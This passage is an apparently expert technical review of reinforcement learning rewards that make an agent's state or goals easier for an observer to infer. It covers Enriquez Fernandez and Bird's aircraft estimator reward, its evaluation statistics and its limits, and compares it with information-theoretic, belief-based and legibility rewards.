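The filter always uses the agent's current policy, so the two stay matched as the agent learns. But each policy update also changes what the filter infers from an action, so the same action in the same state can earn a different reward after an update.

Suppose, for example, that an update raises the near-and-far agent's probability of turning left when far from 0.2 to 0.5 and leaves its behaviour when near unchanged. If the agent is near and turns left, the observer's belief in "near" now rises only to 0.64, instead of 0.82. The action is less informative because the agent would now be more likely to turn left if it were far.

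Standard reinforcement learning doesn't account for this dependence. Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in the policy network, p_θ for the probability of a particular flight under the policy, and R_θ for the total reward of that flight. The average reward changes with θ in two ways:

gradient of average reward = average of [R_θ × ∇ log p_θ] + average of [∇R_θ]

The first term covers the change in how often each flight occurs. The second covers the change in the reward for the same flight when the filter's measurement model changes. In an ordinary task the second term is zero, because the distance to the target doesn't depend on the policy's parameters once the flight is fixed. Soft actor-critic treats rewards as numbers supplied by the environment, so in effect it follows only the first term. Enriquez Fernandez and Bird describe their method as directly optimising the estimator's performance.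 That description fits the reward, but the algorithm can respond to changes in the measurement model only after they affect later rewards. A designer could include the second term by differentiating through the filter, but this would require tracing each parameter's effect through as many as 400 updates.

The omission would matter most for a policy whose mean command is the same in every state. The filter's gain would be zero, so no action could improve the estimate through the observation, and the agent would have no incentive to start varying its commands to make the estimate better. A network with random initial weights is unlikely to produce exactly the same mean command in every state, so training has some variation to amplify.

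Old training data also cause a problem, because soft actor-critic normally saves past steps and learns from them repeatedly. The task reward in a saved step stays correct when the policy changes, but the estimator reward came from a filter that used an earlier policy. Running the old flight through the new filter wouldn't fully fix this, because the new filter's model doesn't match the old policy that chose the actions. Discarding old steps sooner would reduce the problem but require more simulation.

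### The reward depends on an estimate the policy doesn't receive

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually assume that the problem is *Markov*, meaning that the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. The task reward meets this condition, but the estimator reward doesn't if "state" means the four numbers the policy receives. Two aircraft can have the same position, velocity and command, yet one earns 0.95 per second because its filter is 5 m off and the other earns 0.006 because its filter is 50 m off. The filter errors differ because of the initial errors and the earlier commands.

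*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it and not yet received it. If the robot's state doesn't record the request, the same delivery sometimes earns a reward and sometimes doesn't, and a learner that ignores this will behave suboptimally. Problems like the aircraft's are called observer-aware Markov decision processes. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) explains that the agent's reward in these problems depends on what an observer believes about the agent.

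For the aircraft, a critic that receives only the state and action can at best predict the average estimator reward over the filter errors that tend to occur with that state and action. The agent can still learn commands that help the filter on average, but it can't learn to give one command when the estimate is too far east and another when it is too far west, because its inputs are identical in both cases.

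The general remedy is to add the missing information to the state, forming what *Implementation and Comparison of Solution Methods for Decision Processes with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2012) calls an expanded state. Here that would mean adding both the filter's estimate and its covariance, because the filter's next correction depends on both. The policy would need 18 inputs: its present four, the four numbers of the estimate and the ten distinct numbers of the covariance matrix. Policies can learn from such inputs. The controller in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) receives a Kalman filter's estimate of its target and the filter's confidence in that estimate, and training it on the raw camera measurements instead did not produce successful interceptions. But that filter belongs to the aircraft itself, so its output is always available in flight.

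The agent has access to an outside observer's estimate in simulation but not necessarily in flight, where the aircraft would have to run a copy of the observer's filter. The aircraft's own policy, dynamics and commands provide most of the information this requires. It would also need the observer's initial estimate and uncertainty, which may require the communication link that the method is meant to replace. If the observer missed or misread a command, the copy would no longer match the original, and the aircraft would start correcting errors that the observer didn't have.

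The expanded policy would complicate the observer's task less than the aircraft's. The observer already has its estimate and covariance, so it can enter them into the policy and still predict the command at each sigma point. Designers could also give the extra inputs only to the critic, which the aircraft doesn't use after training. That would make the critic's predictions less noisy without requiring the aircraft to carry a copy of the filter, but the agent still couldn't adapt its commands to a particular error.

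Neither of the two policies that Enriquez Fernandez and Bird compare receives the observer's estimate, so the benefit of including it is unknown. A policy without the estimate does have the advantage of working the same way for any observer who has a copy of it. If a policy responds to the observer's estimate and two observers start from different estimates, the aircraft can adapt its commands to only one of them.

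## Does the training make the agent easier to estimate?

In Enriquez Fernandez and Bird's simulations it does, but the size of the benefit depends on how they average the errors and which flights they count. After training, they ran 14,500 episodes with each policy. Every aircraft flew at 16 m/s from a random position and heading. The filter's first estimate had the same kind of random error as in training, and they set its initial covariance to match. The errors at 200 seconds, when the episodes end, were:

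| | Task-only, all flights | Task-only, diverged flights removed | Estimator-trained, all flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean position error | 274.3 m | 21.77 m | 12.15 m |
| Median position error | about 5 m | 3.85 m | 1.29 m |
| Mean velocity error | 14.2 m/s | 4.33 m/s | 2.94 m/s |

Depending on the choice of row and column, the estimator reward cuts the position error by 95.6%, 66.5% or 44.2%.

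### Flights in which the filter loses the aircraft

The mean error of the task-only policy is more than 50 times its median because the flights fall into two groups. In most of them, the filter locates the aircraft to within a few metres. In the others, its estimate drifts far from the true state and doesn't return, which is called *filter divergence*. Enriquez Fernandez and Bird count a flight as diverged if the estimated position leaves a 1 km region centred on the target. By this measure, 4,618 of the task-only flights (31.8%) diverged.

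If the same flights were removed from every average, the figures imply that the diverged flights ended with a mean position error of about 815 m and account for about 95% of the 274.3 m average. Their velocity errors would average about 35 m/s. An estimate with the correct speed but exactly the opposite direction would be off by only 32 m/s, so the filter must often have had the speed wrong as well.

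In the example flights, the aircraft circled the target in about 25 seconds, which at 16 m/s implies a radius of about 64 m. An observer who ignored the commands and always guessed that the aircraft was directly above the target would therefore be wrong by about 64 m. The task-only policy's median error is far smaller than that, but its mean error is four times as large.

Enriquez Fernandez and Bird attribute the divergence to the task-only policy's poor observability. When the commands reveal little, the estimate can drift out of the area where the agent trained. The policy network's output is unreliable there, and the filter uses that output to predict both how the aircraft will turn and which command it will observe. If the output is wrong, the filter moves its estimate along a path that the aircraft isn't flying, and its corrections may push the estimate further away.

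Divergence is therefore one effect of the policy, and removing the diverged flights hides it. Enriquez Fernandez and Bird remove them to give the task-only policy a best case, but keep all the estimator-trained flights, very few of which left the 1 km region. The remaining task-only flights are those in which estimation went comparatively well. Their median error of 3.85 m is roughly the 34th percentile for all task-only flights, but it is compared with the median for all estimator-trained flights. Even with this advantage, the task-only policy's median error is three times that of the estimator-trained policy.

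Other tracking studies also report divergence separately from accuracy, but they treat all filters the same way. *Learned Memory Attenuation in Sage-Husa Kalman Filters for Robust UAV State Estimation* (2026) counts a run as diverged if its error exceeds 100 m, gives the percentage of runs that diverged, and averages errors over the rest. *Tracking an Underwater Target with Unknown Measurement Noise Statistics* (2023) excludes tracks whose final position error exceeds 200 m and reports how many were lost over 10,000 runs. *A Generalized Converted Measurement Kalman Filter* (2025) lists how many of 1,000 tracks each filter lost.

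The aircraft study's limit is looser than these. If the aircraft is 60 m east of the target and the filter places it 400 m west, the error is 460 m, but the estimate is still inside the region. A 100 m limit would probably remove more flights from both policies. But the looser rule depends only on the estimate, so an observer could apply it during a flight and restart the filter. A rule based on the error requires the true position, which the observer doesn't have.

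The estimator-trained policy had "very few" diverged flights, and its mean error of 12.15 m gives a rough upper limit on their share. If those flights also ended about 815 m off, a divergence rate of 1.5% would account for the entire mean error, so the true rate would have to be lower than that, compared with 31.8% for the task-only policy.

The difference in divergence rates also explains most of the gap at moderate accuracy. The filter located the aircraft to within 10 m in about 90% of estimator-trained flights and 60% of task-only flights. Excluding diverged flights raises the task-only figure to about 88%, assuming none of them ended within 10 m. For an observer who needs only 10 m accuracy, the main benefit of the training is that the filter rarely diverges. An observer who needs accuracy of 2 or 3 m also benefits in the flights that don't diverge.

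The estimator-trained policy still produces some large errors, which is why its mean error of 12.15 m is nine times its median of 1.29 m. About 90% of its errors are below 10 m, so the worst tenth must average at least about 75 m. Among the worst tenth of flights, the two policies perform similarly once the diverged task-only flights are excluded.

### How the error changes during a flight

The filter's initial position error averages about 63 m under both policies. Over all flights, the mean position error grows from the start under the task-only policy and falls only slightly after 160 seconds, while under the estimator-trained policy it falls throughout the flight. The mean velocity error rises at first under both policies and starts to fall after about 75 seconds.

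When the diverged flights are excluded, the two policies have similar position errors for the first 15 seconds, which is roughly how long the aircraft takes to reach the target. The task-only policy's error then rises to 45 m and slowly declines for most of the remaining time. The estimator-trained policy's error drops to about 30 m, stays there until around 80 seconds, and then declines to 12.15 m by the end.

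This pattern fits the thought experiment about circling, since the task-only aircraft is easier to read on its way to the target than in orbit. Enriquez Fernandez and Bird note that early in the flight, the filter's estimates can even be better under this policy than under the estimator-trained one. The estimator-trained aircraft keeps giving useful information in orbit, but the filter needs several laps to make good use of it. An observer who has to act within the first minute would therefore gain less from the training than the final errors suggest. In flights where the filter doesn't diverge, the training lowers the mean error at that stage from roughly 45 m to 30 m.

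### What changed in the commands

The two policies fly nearly the same path. Enriquez Fernandez and Bird show one example flight for each, with starting conditions taken from a flight of median performance. Both aircraft fly rough circles, with the task-only circle centred approximately on the target and the estimator-trained one slightly to the east.

The circle's shift suggests that the estimator-trained policy responds to compass direction, but a shift alone would not make the agent easier to estimate. The useful difference must be in how the commands vary along the circle.

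The singular values of the observability matrix point the same way. Enriquez Fernandez and Bird calculated them at every point of the example flights and averaged them:

| Singular value | Task-only | Estimator-trained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 0.744 | 39.873 | 54 |
| Second | 0.072 | 1.012 | 14 |
| Third | 0.007 | 0.031 | 4 |
| Smallest | practically zero | practically zero | |

The estimator-trained policy's commands respond much more strongly to three combinations of the state variables. The smallest singular value is practically zero for both policies, so Enriquez Fernandez and Bird conclude that neither is fully observable at any single point.

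However, no policy with a single command could pass this test. At any point, the aircraft can shift slightly in some direction without changing the expected command, just as a walker can follow a contour line without changing height. The aircraft turns the same way everywhere, so after the shift it flies a parallel path. Since the test uses the same policy gradient for all four commands, none of the predicted commands changes. The test therefore gives zero for any such policy, whether or not it is readable.

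The stripped observability matrix, which combines points along the flight, can distinguish them. Enriquez Fernandez and Bird built it backwards from the end of each example flight, half a second at a time, to focus on the orbit. For the estimator-trained policy, the smallest singular value rose from 0 to 1 once the matrix covered about 50 seconds, or two laps. All the singular values were larger than those for the task-only policy, though Enriquez Fernandez and Bird conclude that the task-only sequence is also observable to some degree. The errors over 14,500 flights are stronger evidence, because this comparison uses only one flight per policy and the stripped matrix can have full rank even when the bearing is unrecoverable.

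The largest singular value is 39.873, which means that changing the state by one unit (a metre or a metre per second) in the most revealing direction would change each of the four pseudocontrols by about 20, if they all changed equally. A change of only about 6 takes the aircraft from nearly full right bank to nearly full left bank. So in at least part of the flight, the policy's mean pseudocontrol either switches very abruptly as the state changes or reaches values far beyond those that affect the bank angle.

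Values beyond that range would matter because the filter receives the pseudocontrol before the tanh function limits it. Pseudocontrols of 3 and 6 both bank the aircraft at practically 30 degrees, but for the filter they are 18 standard deviations apart. An agent could therefore encode its position in differences that don't affect its flight or reduce its task reward, and that a person watching the aircraft couldn't see. The published results neither show that the agent does this nor rule it out. Repeating the evaluation with a filter that receives the bank angle, with some measurement error, would settle the question.

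### The effect on tracking

The estimator-trained policy tracks the target almost as well as the task-only policy. At the 80th percentile of flights, the task reward was 80.1 for the task-only policy and 79.1 for the estimator-trained one, a difference of 1.2%. The task-only policy did slightly better at every percentile. These rewards exclude the estimator reward, so a better estimate can't make up for worse tracking.

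The maximum total is 200, for an aircraft that stays directly above the target for the whole flight. The reward falls nonlinearly with distance, so 1.2% less reward doesn't mean that the aircraft flew 1.2% further from the target. Enriquez Fernandez and Bird suggest that the loss is small because many policies earn nearly the same task reward, and the estimator reward selects one that makes the agent easier to estimate.

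### Can the observer trust the filter's stated uncertainty?

An observer also needs to know how accurate each estimate is. The filter's covariance gives a standard deviation for every state variable. If the errors are Gaussian and the filter is well calibrated, the true error should be within one standard deviation about 68% of the time. In the example flights, it was within that range much less often:

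| State variable | Task-only: stated standard deviation | Task-only: time within it | Estimator-trained: stated standard deviation | Estimator-trained: time within it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x position | 0.5–2.0 m | 20.7% | 0.2–1.4 m | 33.2% |
| y position | 0.8–2.0 m | 25.9% | 0.3–1.0 m | 31.9% |
| x velocity | 0.25–0.60 m/s | 17.5% | 0.20–0.45 m/s | 28.2% |
| y velocity | 0.25–0.55 m/s | 16.5% | 0.16–0.40 m/s | 25.2% |

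The standard deviations are the ranges the filter settled into. The estimates were good in both flights. Over the last 100 seconds, the mean position errors in x and y were 2.24 m and 2.62 m for the task-only policy, and 0.64 m and 0.85 m for the estimator-trained policy, even though its filter had started with the larger error. The mean velocity errors were 1.01 and 1.11 m/s for the task-only policy, and 0.43 and 0.45 m/s for the estimator-trained one.

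As Enriquez Fernandez and Bird report, the estimates are more consistent with the filter's covariance under the estimator-trained policy, but the filter is still overconfident. If the errors are Gaussian and centred on zero, the percentages imply that the true standard deviation was 2.3 to 3.1 times the stated one under that policy, compared with 3.0 to 4.8 times under the task-only policy.

An error of this size could be dangerous for a second aircraft that relied on the filter. Suppose the filter's estimated standard deviation is 1 m and the second aircraft allows for errors of up to 3 m. The error would exceed 3 m about 0.3% of the time if the filter were well calibrated, but 23% of the time if the true standard deviation were 2.5 m.

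Overconfidence may also contribute to divergence. As the covariance shrinks, so does the Kalman gain, and the filter corrects its estimate less when the commands contradict it. If the covariance is too small, the filter can fail to recover from an error that the commands would otherwise have allowed it to correct.

Part of the problem may be that the filter predicts the next state using the policy's expected command, while the aircraft follows a command with a random component. On a circle with a radius of 64 m, this random component typically changes the velocity by about 0.2 m/s in one half-second step, which is as large as some of the filter's standard deviations for velocity. The covariance will be too small unless it allows for these disturbances. Since the filter also receives the actual command, a designer could remove this source of error by using that command in the prediction.

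Two flights are not enough to measure calibration well, because the errors at successive steps of a flight are closely related. *Tracking an Underwater Target with Unknown Measurement Noise Statistics* uses a test called the average normalised estimation error squared, which scales each squared error by the filter's covariance and averages the results over many runs, 500 in that paper. If the average is higher than chance would explain, the covariance is too small and the filter is called "optimistic". Enriquez Fernandez and Bird's 14,500 flights per policy would allow a far more precise version of this test.

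### Limits of the comparison

The large number of flights makes the results precise for these two policies. Chance variation in the starting conditions would change the 31.8% divergence rate by less than one percentage point. But Enriquez Fernandez and Bird appear to report only one trained policy of each type. Training from different random weights produces a different policy, so the task-only policy they tested could be unusually hard or easy to estimate. Testing ten policies of each type would give some idea of this variation, which more flights with the same policy wouldn't measure. Some of the improvement could also come from the estimator-trained policy's longer training.

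The results also depend on the filter, since the same type of filter provided the reward in training and measured the result. A particle filter, which represents the belief with many possible states, could describe a ring-shaped belief and might lose fewer of the task-only aircraft. Enriquez Fernandez and Bird expect better observability to improve the estimate and to reduce the computing time or human effort needed to reach an estimate of a given quality. This is reasonable if the additional information is in commands that other observers can see, but their evaluation includes no other estimator and no human observers.

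Besides having exact commands and the correct policy, the simulated observer never misses a command or has to account for wind. No second aircraft uses the estimate to decide where to fly, so the experiment doesn't show whether the remaining errors are small enough for coordination. The median error of 1.29 m would be small enough for two aircraft that stay 100 m apart, but the occasional errors of 75 m or more would be too large.

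Readable policies looked different in earlier experiments. According to the 2026 paper, the 2023 conference paper found that a policy trained with an improvised estimator reward followed a preferred path that let the filter identify the true state uniquely, while the task-only policy flew a rough circle. The 2026 paper also cites the 2024 paper, *Enabling Inter-Vehicle Coordination Through Observable Control Policies*, for the observation that an aircraft trained only on the task tends to fly straight to the target and circle it tightly.

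In the earlier experiments, the readable policy earned more task reward than the task-only policy. Adding a second objective can't raise the best achievable task reward, so the task-only policy must have earned less than it could have. Such differences between trained policies could easily be larger than the 1.2% drop in task reward measured in 2026. They could also account for some of the change from a distinctive path to a nearly ordinary circle, since the 2026 paper doesn't separate the effect of the new reward from chance differences between training runs.

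## What else can be rewarded besides a small estimation error?

Enriquez Fernandez and Bird's reward trains the agent for one particular filter. A designer who doesn't know who will be watching could instead reward the agent for how much information its actions carry about its hidden state, regardless of how an observer uses it. If the designer expects a particular observer, such as a pedestrian who assumes that a robot is taking a sensible route, the reward could depend on the belief that observer would form.

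### The information in an action

Strouse and colleagues train their agent Alice alone and introduce her observer, Bob, only afterwards. They therefore need a reward that doesn't refer to Bob. They use *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much seeing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Alice maximises

average task reward + β × I(action; goal | state)

The second part, called action information, measures how much her action reveals about her goal to someone who can see her state. She learns to reveal the goal if β is positive and to hide it if β is negative.

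To turn this into a reward for each step, Strouse and colleagues average Alice's policies for the different goals into a *base policy*, weighting each goal g by its probability ρ(g):

π₀(a | s) = sum over all goals g of ρ(g) × π(a | s, g)

This is how Alice would appear to act to someone who had no idea of her goal. The more her policy for the actual goal differs from it, the more her action reveals. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the difference:

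D(s, g) = sum over all actions a of π(a | s, g) × log₂[π(a | s, g) ÷ π₀(a | s)]

Averaged over many episodes, D gives the action information, so the modified reward at each step is

task reward + β × D(s, g)

Suppose Alice turns left with probability 0.9 under one goal and 0.2 under another, and the goals are equally likely. Her base policy therefore turns left with probability 0.55. D is 0.42 bits under the first goal and 0.37 under the second, or 0.40 on average. If she always turned left under one goal and always right under the other, D would be 1 bit, the most an observer can learn about two equally likely goals.

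D depends on Alice's action probabilities, not on the action she draws. Under the first goal, turning right would mislead Bob, but it earns her the same bonus as turning left. The aircraft's estimator reward, by contrast, falls when a random command increases the filter's error.

Each training update moves the policy in the direction

advantage × ∇ log π(a | s, g) + β × ∇D(s, g)

The advantage is how much the modified reward from this step onwards exceeds the prediction for this state and goal. The first term makes Alice more likely to choose actions that lead to task reward, or to places where her later actions will be revealing. The second term changes her action probabilities in the present state so that her policies for different goals differ more. The aircraft's gradient also has two terms, but soft actor-critic in effect uses only the first. Strouse and colleagues can include the second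 because D is a short formula that is easy to differentiate, unlike a filter with 400 updates.

If Bob sees where Alice goes but not her actions, they use *state information* instead:

I(state; goal) = average of log₂[p(s | g) ÷ p(s)]

Here p(s | g) is how often Alice visits state s under goal g, and p(s) is how often she visits it overall. If she spends 10% of her steps in a cell under one goal and 2% under the other, the overall figure is 6%, and a visit under the first goal counts for log₂(10 ÷ 6), or 0.74 bits. The program has to count visits to every state under every goal and adjust Alice's policies for the goals she doesn't currently have, because a cell identifies one goal only if she avoids it under the others. Counting is easy in a small grid, but an aircraft's continuous state would need an approximate density model.

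### Two games with Alice and Bob

Strouse and colleagues' first game takes place on a 5 × 5 grid with a goal in the top-left or top-right corner. Reaching the correct corner earns 1 point and reaching the wrong one loses 1. With β = 0.025, Alice usually starts by moving sideways towards the correct corner, so her first move reveals which corner it is. With β = −0.025, she goes up as far as she can before turning. Both routes can be equally short, so neither has to reduce her task reward.

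They then froze Alice's policy and trained Bob, a recurrent neural network that watches her and heads for the goal himself. They trained five Alices of each type and ten Bobs for each Alice, and reported the best Bob for each Alice. Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice hid it than when she revealed it. When Alice was trained without the information term, his time fell in between, closer to his time with the revealing Alices, so most of the 30% comes from the penalty on information and the rest from the reward for it.

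The second game requires each player to pick up a key before opening one of two doors. Alice has a separate key for each door and a master key on a longer route. With β = 0.25 she took the shortest route, as she did without the information term, and Bob beat or tied her in about 100% of episodes. With β = −0.25 she learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs, and Bob then beat or tied her much less than half the time. An information term can make an agent give up task reward. But neither game tests whether Alice would give up reward to reveal her goal, since revealing it did not reduce her reward in the first game and the shortest route already revealed it in the second.

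### What the bits leave out

Strouse and colleagues describe mutual information as an upper bound on what Bob can infer. When it is zero, no observer can guess the goal from Alice's actions better than chance, but even when it is high, a Bob with limited computing power may fail to infer the goal. Although their method needs no explicit model of Bob, it rewards Alice as though he knew her policy for every goal. In the experiments, Bob learned these policies by training alongside her.

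More information doesn't always mean fewer mistakes. Suppose there are two equally likely goals, and one policy always leaves an observer 90% sure of one of them. Another policy reveals the goal with certainty 80% of the time and reveals nothing otherwise. An observer who picks the likelier goal is wrong 10% of the time in both cases, but the first policy conveys 0.53 bits and the second 0.8. Strouse and colleagues point out that uncertainty and error rise together for a single belief about two goals, but this doesn't hold for averages of several beliefs.

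The step-by-step bonus also doesn't account for what Bob already knows. If every action reveals which of two goals Alice has, the policy earns 1 bit per step. After five steps it has earned 5 bits, although Bob had only 1 bit to learn. In the aircraft problem, a similar bonus could reward a policy whose commands kept revealing the distance to the target but never the bearing.

A hidden state that moves adds another difficulty. Mutual information is the observer's uncertainty before seeing the actions minus its uncertainty afterwards. Alice can't change the initial uncertainty, because the simulator draws her goal, but an aircraft can increase it by wandering all over the training area. The aircraft could then earn more bits per command because the observer has more to learn, yet leave its position less certain than if it had stayed near the target.

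### Uncertainty about the whole path

Molloy and Nair (2021), in *Smoother Entropy for Active State Trajectory Estimation and Obfuscation in POMDPs*, avoid this difficulty by penalising the uncertainty that remains. The *smoother entropy* is

H(X₀, …, X_T | Y₀, …, Y_T, U₀, …, U_T₋₁)

where the X are the states along the path, the Y are the measurements and the U are the controls. It is zero if an observer can reconstruct the entire path exactly. The controller minimises the expected task cost plus β times this entropy, with a positive β to help the observer and a negative one to hinder it.

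Measuring uncertainty over the whole path avoids counting the same uncertainty more than once. Suppose a robot drives at a known speed down one of two corridors, and the observer has no idea which. The observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the robot's position at each of ten steps, which adds up to 10 bits. But the uncertainty about the whole path is only 1 bit, because learning the corridor at one step reveals it for all the others.

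The smoother entropy can nevertheless be split into steps:

smoother entropy = sum over steps of (uncertainty added by the move − information gained from the measurement)

Molloy and Nair show how to calculate this sum, and an equivalent one, from a belief that the controller updates. This lets standard planning algorithms minimise or maximise the smoother entropy. They also use an earlier result that gives upper and lower bounds on the best possible estimator's probability of getting the path wrong. Both bounds fall as the smoother entropy falls, but a poor estimator can still do worse.

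In the simulation, a robot starts in an unknown cell of a 4 × 4 grid and has ten steps to reach a corner. A noisy sensor counts the walls around it, and one attempted move in five fails. With β = 1, the robot often waits to collect readings before moving. Over 5,000 runs, an estimator that chose the most probable path got at least part of the path wrong 49.5% of the time, compared with 54.2% when the robot pursued only its task. Penalising the separate uncertainties at each step gave an error rate of 51.6%. Waiting also made the robot miss the corner more often, in 18.2% of runs instead of 2.3%.

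The derivation of Molloy and Nair's reward assumes a fixed measurement model, so using the reward for the aircraft would take more than changing the simulator. Their controller acts on measurements that the estimator also receives, so its choices give the estimator no further information about the state. They help only by moving the robot, or keeping it still, so that the measurements are more useful. The aircraft's commands depend on a state the observer can't see, so a designer would have to treat the commands as the measurements, and the measurement model would then change with every policy update.

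### Rewarding an observer's belief

A designer who uses information measures assumes an ideal observer. Miura and Zilberstein's *observer-aware Markov decision process* (2021) lets the designer specify how a particular observer reasons. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* explains that this model has the states, actions and dynamics of an ordinary decision problem. It adds a set of possible types of agent (such as agents with different goals), a rule that gives the observer's belief about the type after each history of states and actions, and a reward that depends on this belief.

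Miura and Zilberstein usually take the belief rule from work by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) on how people interpret actions. The observer assumes that an agent with goal g mostly makes good choices for that goal:

π_obs(a | s, g) is proportional to exp(Q_g(s, a) ÷ τ)

Q_g(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect under goal g if it takes action a and then acts optimally. τ controls how many mistakes the observer expects the agent to make. If two actions have Q-values that differ by 1, the observer gives the better one a probability of 0.73 when τ is 1 and 0.88 when τ is 0.5.

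The observer then applies Bayes' rule with π_obs in place of the agent's real policy. A pedestrian can reason this way without a copy of a robot's policy, since it only requires some idea of what a robot with each goal would sensibly do. It also solves the problem of the changing measurement model, because the observer's assumptions stay the same as the agent learns, so an action always has the same effect on a given belief. However, the agent learns to be clear to an imagined observer, and its behaviour may confuse real people if they interpret its movements differently. Tian and colleagues' Policy Belief Learning, designed for partners in card games, instead learns the belief model from play.

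Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, who wrote *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, extend the framework to observers who see only part of the scene. They also allow the hidden variable to change over time, so it can be the agent's present state or next action as well as its goal. After an observation o, the observer's belief in a new state s′ is proportional to

sum over all s and a of O(o | a, s′) × P(s′ | s, a) × π_obs(a | s) × old belief in s

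O(o | a, s′) is the probability of the observation. This is the filtering procedure used for the aircraft, with an assumed policy and an extra factor for what the observer can see.

As with the estimator reward, the state alone isn't enough for planning, because a detour can be worthwhile only while the observer is undecided about the goal. The state and the observer's belief together are enough, because the current belief and the next observation determine the next belief. To track the belief, the agent has to know what the observer saw. Lepers and colleagues consider this realistic when observations are deterministic, for example when the agent knows which cells are visible.

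This makes planning computationally demanding. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, and a tiny change in belief can cause a jump in the value of the best plan. Even with a fixed number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general algorithm for such problems. Lepers and colleagues allowed their solver up to an hour for each small maze.

### Legible, explicable and predictable behaviour

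Rewarding different properties of the observer's belief produces different kinds of readable behaviour. *Legible* behaviour makes the agent's goal easy to tell. Its reward is minus the distance between b, the observer's belief about the goal, and b*, the belief that puts all the probability on the true goal. If the observer gives three goals probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is the true one, the distance is about 0.62.

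Lepers and colleagues' maze for this reward has three possible goals, and the observer can see the agent only in one row and on arrival. When the goal is on the left, the agent goes to the leftmost visible cell instead of taking the direct way up into the middle of the visible row. It then leaves and re-enters that cell several times before going on to the goal. Each appearance strengthens the observer's belief in the left goal. Its disappearances help too, because an agent with another goal might have moved along the visible row instead. A deterministic policy based only on location couldn't do this, because it would make the same move every time it left the cell and so would either never return or keep returning forever.

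*Explicable* behaviour matches what the observer expects from an agent with some purpose. To reward it, Lepers and colleagues add an imaginary, randomly acting agent to the list of possible types and penalise the observer's belief in that type. In the same maze with the same left goal, the agent now goes straight to the middle of the visible row. The observer can quickly see that the agent isn't wandering at random, but learns little about which of the three goals is correct because the path fits them all.

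An agent can be rewarded for *predictable* behaviour, which makes its next action or state easy to guess. The reward is minus the probability that the observer's best guess is wrong. When Lepers and colleagues applied this reward to actions, with no penalty for moving, the agent chose "down" forever and never reached its goal. The observer guessed every action correctly but believed the agent was in a different part of the maze. Adding a small penalty for each move fixed the problem. Similarly, a steadily circling aircraft can be predictable without revealing where it is.

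The legible agent scored −3.59 for the left goal and −3.10 for the middle one, on a measure that combines legibility with a penalty of 0.01 per move. An agent that simply took an optimal route scored −4.12 and −3.56, so the legible agent improved on it by about 13% for each goal. In another maze, where the observer noticed the agent only half the time it was in view, the legible agent took a longer route with more visible cells and scored −3.02 instead of −3.26. These averages come from 1,000 simulated runs, scored with the same observer model that the agent planned for and without human observers.

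### Rewarding distinctive actions

Belief-based planning is expensive largely because the observer remembers the past. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa's original measure of legibility for robots uses the path so far, and compares how much of a detour it would be for each goal:

P(path so far | g) is proportional to exp(−cost so far − lowest remaining cost to g) ÷ exp(−lowest cost from the start to g)

Suppose a robot starts 10 steps from each of two goals, A and B, and takes 3 steps. If it is now 7 steps from A and 9 from B, it has made no detour if it is heading to A, but a 2-step detour if it is heading to B. The weights are 1 for A and exp(−2), or 0.135, for B, so an observer who initially considered the goals equally likely gives A a probability of 0.88.

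Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, use a simpler method from their earlier work, the *policy-legible Markov decision process*. It judges each state and action without looking at the past. With equally likely goals, the reward for action a in state s when the true goal is g is

r_leg(s, a) = P(s, a | g) ÷ (sum of P(s, a | g′) over all possible goals g′)

An action with a probability of 0.8 under each of three goals gets a reward of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8), or 1/3. An action with a probability of 0.3 under the true goal and 0.05 under each of the other two gets 0.3/(0.3 + 0.05 + 0.05), or 0.75. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* prints a shortened formula without the denominator, but the comparison between goals depends on it. With the numerator alone, the uninformative action would get the larger reward, 0.8 against 0.3.

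The agent maximises r_leg in place of the task reward. The task still influences r_leg, because the probabilities come from how useful each action is for each goal. In an example where the agent must collect one of several apples, it stays as far from the others as it can instead of taking the most direct route. Since r_leg depends only on the current state and action, ordinary planning or reinforcement learning can maximise it. Faria and colleagues say their earlier work found solutions faster than competing methods and produced equally legible behaviour.

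Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, go further and leave the training unchanged. Their agent has a fixed set of trained policies, and the observer has to tell which one it is following. When the agent chooses an action, it adds a bonus to the action's usual value Q:

Q_leg(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × log P(true policy | a, s)

The last factor is the observer's belief in the true policy after seeing this one action, assuming all the policies were equally likely beforehand. In the experiments, the observer uses the same Q-values as the agent. The policies don't need a destination, so the method also works for an agent that collects rewards as it goes.

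All of these one-step rewards are built from the same belief. The reward r_leg is the belief itself, while Strouse and colleagues' D is the average of its logarithm over the agent's possible actions, up to a constant and the choice of logarithm base. The logarithm penalises misleading actions more heavily. For example, reducing the belief from 0.5 to 0.01 lowers r_leg by 0.49 but lowers the natural logarithm by 3.9.

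The methods also differ in whether they account for how clear later actions will be. Persiani and Hellström add a bonus for the present action to a Q-function that predicts only task reward, so their agent won't take a detour to reach a place where its next actions would be clearer. An agent trained on r_leg or on Strouse and colleagues' reward can learn to take such a detour.

Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, report results for a task in which an agent travels through tunnels, collecting reward on cells of its own colour and avoiding obstacles. Cells of other colours neither help nor harm it, but walking on them suggests that it is following a different policy:

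| Weight α | Legibility | Reward ratio, own colour | Reward ratio, other colours | Tunnels completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 95% |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 87% |

Raising α to 1 produces most of the gain in legibility. Raising it further to 5 adds only 0.03, while the share of tunnels the agent fails to complete rises from 5% to 13%.

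### How the rewards compare

For the aircraft, the choice of reward depends mainly on whether it can handle a continuous state that keeps changing. The one-step legibility rewards were designed for a fixed goal or policy, and the methods that plan over beliefs have so far solved only small grids. The estimator reward handles the aircraft's state with a single filter update per step, but it relies on an observer who has the right filter and a copy of the policy.

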